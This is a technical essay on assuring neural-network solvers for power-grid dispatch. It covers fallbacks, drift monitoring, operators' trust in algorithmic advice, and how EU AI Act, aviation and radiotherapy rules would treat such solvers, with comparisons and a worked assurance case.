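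On the 40% day, 400 instances remain unsolved after 300 seconds. If some instances will miss the deadline, the program should send infeasible plans to the solver first, then those with the largest gaps. The remaining plans may be feasible with a certified gap of, say, 2.4% against a tolerance of 2%, and the program should report them as such rather than leave them out. In a study of risk, omitting them would probably remove the most stressed cases and make the grid look safer than it is.

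**Keeping the last safe plan** is a common last resort in live control, but the plan may become unsafe within five minutes. A plan with A at 60 MW and B at 40 MW falls 10 MW short if demand rises to 110 MW. A better fallback is a rule stored with each accepted plan, such as "A stays at 60 MW and B follows demand". That rule works for any demand from 60 to 160 MW, as long as B can change its output fast enough. The program can check the rule against the forecast before accepting the plan, then follow the rule if the next plan fails.

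### Drift and retraining

After a neural solver is trained, conditions on the grid change gradually as well as through sudden outages. If a new data centre uses 10 MW day and night, total demand may stay within its permitted range while demand at 3 a.m. becomes unlike anything in the training data. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that measures how far the distribution of inputs and outputs in operation has moved from the distribution during training, and raises an alert above a threshold. An alert doesn't show that any answer is wrong, but it is a reason to check.

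The fallback rate is a second indicator and takes no extra effort to collect. At a normal rate of 1%, about three of the day's 288 dispatches go to the fallback. If failures were independent, ten or more in a day would occur by chance only about once in three to four years. Failures cluster, so ten in a day may just reflect hot weather, but the operator should check the cause. Gradual increases also matter because they use up time that the fallback needs on a bad day.

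Neither indicator detects mistakes that pass the checks. To find them, the operator can send a random 1% of accepted plans, about 1,000 a year, to the exact solver and a detailed simulation. If none of these plans fails, and they are independent, the failure rate among accepted plans is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

Emergencies are harder to handle because they may be over before any performance statistic changes. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns of erratic decisions during natural disasters and other events that are poorly represented in the training data. An operator can decide beforehand to suspend automatic action in response to certain events, such as a storm warning, regardless of how well the network is performing.

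Retraining produces a different network, even with the same method and data. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained five agents on simulations of the East China grid, varying only the random numbers used in training. For two of them, all 20,000 test cases fell into the same category of outcome. For each of the other three, between about 15 and 86 cases fell into other categories. These differences are rare, but at 288 decisions a day they will eventually occur.

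The constraint check and the lower-bound calculation don't depend on the network, so they can stay the same after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits of run-time assurance. A worst-case proof, a measured failure rate or a conformal calibration applies only to the network it was made for, so the operator has to repeat it for the new one. The operator also has to repeat the deadline calculation, because a retrained network could have a higher fallback rate on stressed days even if its average gap has improved. The new network can run in shadow beside the old one until it has passed these checks, and the old one should remain available in case the new one performs worse than expected.

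Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while it operates, using what happened when the fallback took over. This may improve the network, but a proof about the network before retraining would no longer apply. Changes to the grid model, the tolerances or the repair step also call for new tests, even if the network stays the same.

### People who cannot check the advice

A grid operator who receives a plan for 1,000 power plants can't check it by eye in five minutes. They may accept a bad plan because the solver is usually right, or refuse a good one because it looks strange. There seem to be few published measurements of how often grid operators make either mistake, so the numbers come from other kinds of work.

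*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions each. About 120 of them had no help and were right about 70% of the time. Four other groups, of about 240 people each, received algorithmic recommendations. In the group whose algorithm was trained only to predict outcomes, people were right about 76% of the time. The average across all five groups was 78.1%, which implies that the other three groups, whose recommendations followed different designs, averaged about 80%. Participants frequently overrode the advice on engineering candidates, and were often right to do so. The task took about twelve minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop paying attention after months of good advice.

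People may also be less willing to use an algorithm when it makes more of the decision. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45% and 86% of participants adopted a pricing algorithm, depending on the round and the algorithm's role. More of them adopted it when it only recommended prices than when they had to let it set them. Adoption fell in later rounds, particularly among participants who had to let the algorithm set prices. These figures measure willingness to use the algorithm, and high adoption would be harmful if the algorithm were wrong.

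People may override an algorithm because they know something it leaves out. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a warehouse where an algorithm recommended a box for each order but didn't account for items that fold or compress. Workers packed some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended, but they also sometimes chose larger ones, possibly to save effort. The log should therefore record the reason for each override, to help distinguish missing constraints from workers' habits.

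The paper's larger subject is advice that people follow only in part. For the two plants, a recommendation to move 3 MW of production from A to B is safe if the operator follows all of it. If the operator lowers A's output but doesn't raise B's, supply falls 3 MW short. A program that gives advice should also test such partial versions, or present the two changes as a single action.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), which draws on observations and interviews, found that UK air traffic controllers build up trust through everyday practice within a wider system of people and procedures. The study is qualitative and does not report how often that trust is correct or mistaken. An operator can measure this in a training simulator by mixing known bad plans with good ones and counting how many of each the staff accept. If they accept 99% of both, human review adds almost no protection.

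**Explanations** may make people more willing to use a system. *Facilitating AI and System Operator Synergy* (2024), on forecasting the next day's demand, calls explainability the key to overcoming operators' reluctance. But explanations don't show that the system's answers are correct. "The network raised B because demand was high" may accurately describe the network's behaviour even if the plan overloads a line.

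An explanation can still help someone find an error. If it lists the plant capacities used for the plan, an operator who knows about a recent fault can spot an outdated figure and reject the plan at once. Some explanations are also proofs. For example, a price of 50 on demand shows that one more megawatt would come from plant B, and it also gives the lower bound of 3,200. But most explanations of a network's output prove nothing about the plan.

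### Pilots and deployments

There is little public evidence from live operations, and the most detailed account concerns cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind and Google automated a system that, from 2016, had recommended settings to data-centre staff. The recommendation system saved around 40% of the energy used in those cooling systems, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found it too laborious to carry out the recommendations by hand and asked for automatic control.

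Every five minutes in the automatic version, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the action with the lowest predicted use that satisfies the safety constraints. The networks therefore do not output the solution themselves. The software discards actions it has low confidence in. It checks the chosen action against a list of constraints written by the operators, and the local control system then checks it against a separate list. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system moves to a neutral state. Staff can switch back to conventional rules at any time.

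Google also limited the automatic version to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. Savings relative to past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and it didn't report how often a check rejected an action or how often staff took back control, which would be more useful to another operator than the energy savings.

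Power grids offer several partial examples. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a prototype in the control centre of the Chinese utility Jiangsu Electric Power. The prototype exchanged data with the utility's energy management system every five minutes and proposed voltage settings in under 20 milliseconds. The reported tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they do not show whether anyone applied the settings.

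GridOptions is a tool that proposes ways to relieve overloaded power lines within the next 24 hours. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room. It offers several plans, and the operators decide which, if any, to carry out. The paper suggests alerting them when the tool recommends an action for the first time, and says that measures of its uncertainty and reliability are still needed.

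ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, helped test learned voltage control in simulation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, addressed the operators' main worries, which were errors in the grid model, line outages and unfamiliar situations. On a 200-bus test grid, agents trained on a model with errors of up to 20% in every line's impedance still performed almost optimally. On a model of New England's own grid, an agent corrected the voltages in one step in all 5,000 scenarios with outages that it had not trained on. But those scenarios contained only ten different outages or pairs of outages, on a grid with about 3,400 branches, so they are much weaker evidence about outages than 5,000 different outages would be.

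A successful pilot by one operator may also be weak evidence of how a grid will perform when many operators use such tools. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators gained AI. Operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves of those with it.

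## What authorities ask for in power, aviation and radiotherapy

After a successful pilot project, an operator may still have to satisfy an authority before using a neural solver. The authority's requirements depend heavily on the field. Aviation and radiotherapy are useful comparisons with power because they also use software to choose actions that could injure people.

| | Power dispatch | Aviation | Radiotherapy |
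|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver decides | How much each plant generates | For example, whether an aircraft should climb or turn to avoid another | The direction, shape and strength of the radiation beams |
| Independent check of an answer | A constraint check and a power-flow calculation | Limited by the seconds available, so most checking happens before approval | A second dose calculation, often with a measurement |
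| Who approves | The grid operator, within the regulators' rules | The aviation authority, before the equipment enters service | A regulator for the software and a physician for each plan |
| Evidence accepted | Records that the grid stayed within its limits | Records of development and testing, stricter where a failure is more dangerous | Agreement between dose calculations, and clinical judgement |

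### North American grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for grids in the US and much of Canada. Its white paper on machine learning in real-time operations is non-binding guidance.

The mandatory standards apply whatever software an operator uses. Operators must keep the grid within its limits and staff their control rooms with certified people. They must assess, at least every 30 minutes, the current state of the grid and the effect of possible failures. They also need a procedure for judging the quality of the data and calculations behind these assessments.

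These standards don't require a proof about a neural network. They also don't guarantee that every answer is checked, because an operator who dispatches every five minutes could issue six plans between two assessments. They set no maximum optimality gap because they concern reliability. Market rules cover plans that are safe but too expensive.

Grid operators tend to present machine learning as help for their staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision support that gives staff real-time insights and recommendations. The certified operator remains responsible for the decision, even when the plan is too large to check by eye.

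### When a dispatch solver is a "safety component" in the EU

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply.

Some neural solvers may not be AI systems under the Act. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some systems that use learned approximations to speed up established optimisation methods. A network that supplies starting points to an exact solver fits this description better than one that replaces the solver.

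For solvers that are AI systems, the central text is the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component in either of two cases:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

The amendment excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

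Whether a dispatch solver meets the definition depends on whether something else would stop a bad plan. Its objective is to lower cost, which suggests that the solver falls outside the definition. But its constraints include the limits of power lines, and a plan that exceeds them could damage equipment or cause a blackout.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) support this reading. They tell providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. They also exclude systems that only optimise cost or efficiency and do not directly protect the physical infrastructure. The table applies the amended Act and the draft guidelines to five uses. Its classifications are inferences, since neither text mentions neural dispatch solvers.

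| Use of the network | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offline planning studies | Very probably not | A slower study follows before anyone acts |
| Dispatch, with a separate check and fallback | Probably not | It optimises cost, and other systems block dangerous plans |
| Dispatch sent straight to the plants, with no such check | Probably | A bad plan could overload equipment |
| Choosing which customers to disconnect to prevent equipment damage | Yes | Its purpose is to limit harm |
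| Supervising another system that performs a safety function | Yes | The draft guidelines list this function |

The draft's examples leave room for dispute. The Commission classifies a system that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision as not high-risk because it has no direct link to potential harm, yet accepts that the system's errors could lead to "suboptimal dispatch" and affect grid stability. A solver that sets power plants' output has a much more direct link. The traffic examples classify software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that analyses traffic flow.

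Having a person approve each plan would not affect whether a system falls within a listed use because, according to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. In several examples, however, the fact that a system only informs an operator counts against classifying it as high-risk. Of two very similar systems that detect anomalies in grid data, only one is high-risk, apparently because it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution. A provider whose product resembles both would need to document the reasons for its classification.

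To be high-risk, the system must also be for use by a company that its government has designated as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same solver could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small energy trader.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predate the July amendment and may change. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the draft states.

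### What the high-risk duties require

If a dispatch solver is high-risk, the Act requires it to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The provider must also test the solver against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act sets no maximum optimality gap or failure rate, so the provider has to propose and justify its own limits.

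In the instructions for the hybrid dispatch solver, the supplier might promise that every released plan costs at most 2% more than the optimum of the stated model and breaks no constraint by more than 0.02 MW. The supplier could also give the share of answers that failed these checks in tests, separately for ordinary and stressed conditions. The buyer would learn much more from this than from a claim that the network is "99% accurate".

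The robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, is one accepted way to meet it, so the fallback counts as evidence of robustness. The provider must also design the system to record events automatically.

Human oversight requires that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override an answer and stop the system. They must also know that people tend to trust automation too much. To meet this duty for a plan covering 1,000 power plants, the operator needs more than a stop button. The operator also needs a display of the largest violations, the gap and the age of the data, and enough time to switch to the fallback.

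For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside certification body. No independent engineer has to repeat the provider's tests before the solver goes into service, so the quality of those tests is especially important. National authorities can inspect the documents later.

Under the amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the technical standards are late again.

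The Act applies to a high-risk solver that enters service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This rule is hard to apply to neural solvers because retraining changes millions of parameters but may leave the design as it was, and the amended article does not mention retraining.

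### Aviation: evidence about how the network was made

Engineers trace each part of conventional aircraft software to a written requirement. They cannot do this with a network's parameters, which have no individual meaning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for *learning assurance*, planned activities to find and correct errors in how a network learns.

EASA set out the approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Applied to a solver, the main steps are:

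1. The developer writes down what the network must do and the conditions in which it must do it.
2. The developer shows that the data are correct and cover those conditions.
3. The developer records how training was done and tests the network on separate data.
4. The developer shows that the version on the aircraft's computer still meets the requirements.

The conditions in the first step form the *operational design domain*. For the two-plant network, the domain might be a demand of 40 to 100 MW, a capacity of 50 to 60 MW at plant A, and all lines in service. The data have to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. A thousand examples with high demand and a thousand with reduced capacity at A are not enough if no example has both. In service, a monitor has to detect when conditions leave the domain.

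Aviation's strictest target is that a failure that could destroy a large airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could hardly show that a system meets this target. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying constantly. Designers therefore also rely on independent backups and on evidence about how they developed the system.

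A proposed design for drone collision avoidance shows how this evidence might be combined. The ACAS Xu system stores the solutions of an optimisation problem in large tables, and researchers have trained much smaller networks to imitate them. The design uses a network only where a verifier has proved that the network's advice agrees with the tables, and uses the tables everywhere else. This resembles a hybrid dispatch solver, except that where to use the fallback is decided before the flight, when there is plenty of time.

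EASA's concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, with separate proposals to follow for particular areas of aviation. The European Union has since amended its aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

EASA's work is meant to fit with ED-324 (also numbered ARP6983), a technical standard that a joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been drafting. The standard is planned to cover only networks that finish training before they enter service. A dispatch solver that kept learning during operation would need a different kind of evidence.

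### Radiotherapy: a correct dose may not be the best one

A radiotherapy plan has to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. A network can predict the dose for each part of the body or propose machine settings directly. A program independent of the planning software then recalculates the dose from those settings. Before treating the patient, staff often also deliver the plan to a measuring device.

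The American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended in 2018 that at least 95% of the measured points pass a test that combines tolerances of 3% in dose and 2 mm in position. The physician reviews the plan and decides whether to use it.

The dose check confirms that the machine will deliver the planned dose, but it can't show that no better plan exists. Suppose two beams must together give a tumour 60 gray, the unit of radiation dose. Beam 1 gives the rectum 0.5 gray for each gray it gives the tumour, and beam 2 gives the rectum 0.3 gray. Beam 2 also passes through the hip, so it may give the tumour at most 40 gray.

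A network outputs a plan with 30 gray from each beam, which gives the rectum 15 + 9 = 24 gray. The second program calculates 24.2 gray, a difference of less than 1%, so the plan passes the dose check. A plan with 20 gray from beam 1 and 40 from beam 2 would also pass, but it would give the rectum only 10 + 12 = 22 gray.

A lower bound can find what the dose check misses. If the beams give the tumour p and q gray, every permitted plan has p + q = 60 and q no greater than 40. The rectum therefore receives

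0.5p + 0.3q = 0.5(p + q) − 0.2q ≥ 30 − 8 = 22 gray.

This is the same argument as for the two power plants, and it proves that the network's plan gives the rectum a dose about 9% higher than necessary. Real plans involve many organs, and sparing one can mean a higher dose to another. A bound applies only to a specified weighting of the organs, so the physician still has to judge whether that weighting suits the patient.

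Clinical results also suggest that acceptable plans are often not the best available. In the prostate study by McIntosh and colleagues, at least a quarter of the patients in treatment had a plan from the algorithm that their physicians accepted but did not prefer to the human one. If the physicians had not seen a human plan, they might have approved those plans without knowing that they could have had one they liked better.

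### An assurance case for the dispatch solver

Regulators and engineers often bring different kinds of evidence together in an *assurance case*. They start with a claim about a system in a stated setting, then use an argument to divide it into smaller claims, until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. This format exposes claims that have no evidence.

Suppose an operator wants to use the hybrid dispatch solver every five minutes on a particular grid. The main claim is that the solver will be no more dangerous than the exact solver it replaces, and that every released plan will cost at most 2% more than the optimum of the dispatch model. The case could look like this:

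| Claim | Argument | Evidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released plans satisfy the stated constraints | A separate program tests every plan and blocks failures | The program's code, tests with known bad plans, and logs | The operator can produce it now |
| Released plans are within 2% of the model's optimum | Prices on the constraints give a lower bound | The prices and a recalculated bound for each plan | Available for linear dispatch |
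| Released plans satisfy the AC equations | An AC power flow tests every plan | Results of each calculation, including failures to converge | The method exists, but the operator must test it with this solver |
| A plan always arrives on time | The exact solver or a simple rule takes over | Running times when many answers fail and demand is high | The operator must measure it on this grid |
| Hazards that no check covers are no more common than before | The new plans resemble those that have worked in the past | A long record of the network's own plans on the real grid | **Missing** |

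The last row is easy to overlook. An exact solver may have run a grid for twenty years, and that record gives some evidence about hazards that nobody wrote into the model. But the evidence covers only the exact solver's plans, and a network can choose different ones that pass the same checks.

In the two-plant example, the exact solver always returns 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B when demand is 100 MW. The network's repaired plan takes 58.03 MW from A and 41.97 MW from B, and it passes a 2% cost test if the predicted price is good enough. Suppose a worn connection at plant B overheats above 41 MW, and the operator's data do not show this fault. The network's plan could overheat the connection on the first day, even if B had run at 40 MW for twenty years without trouble.

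Simulation can't supply the evidence for this row, because the simulator contains only known hazards. Shadow running can't either, because the grid isn't run on the network's plans. Klamkin and colleagues tested their solver on generated instances, which doesn't supply the evidence either. An operator could begin to collect it by using the network in mild conditions and keeping its plans close to ones that have already worked, but rare hazards could take years to appear.

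The operator could also weaken the main claim to "Every released plan passes the listed checks". This version needs no evidence for the last row, but it drops the claim that the new solver is as safe as the old one. A reviewer should watch for this change between drafts.

### Which evidence should be enough?

Experts disagree about how much each kind of evidence should count. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, argue that provable guarantees are essential when a network makes critical decisions on its own and a mistake could be harmful or expensive. They recommend proofs for safety- or security-critical uses but, because proofs take a lot of computation, suggest less computationally demanding diagnostic methods for other uses.

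A proof covers rare inputs that no tester would think to try. But for large power networks, the proved limits can be so loose that they rule out solvers that work well, and they hold only for the grid assumed in the proof.

A statistical record relies on fewer assumptions about how the system works than a proof about the network does. If it comes from live operation, it also captures the effects of late data, rounding errors and mistakes in the surrounding software, which the proof leaves out. This is a strong reason to demand one. But a record takes a long time to build, provides little evidence about conditions that occur once in ten years, and loses much of its value when the operator retrains the network.

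Supporters of run-time checks would judge each answer and focus less on the network that produced it. Hobbs and colleagues take roughly this view of control systems. The European Commission also gives weight to backup systems, but only when deciding whether a system is high-risk. Critics can reply that run-time checks catch only the hazards their designers listed.

The case for a run-time check is strongest in economic dispatch. A program can test the constraints and cost of every plan in much less than five minutes, and an exact solver is available if a plan fails. Also requiring a proof about the neural network would add little assurance about the constraints or cost. A live record is still necessary for hazards that the checks don't cover.

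In collision avoidance, a pilot or an autopilot may have only seconds to act, so more of the evidence has to be gathered before the flight. A radiotherapy department has hours or days, and could use some of that time to calculate a lower bound or a second plan, which would give the physician evidence that the dose check cannot provide.
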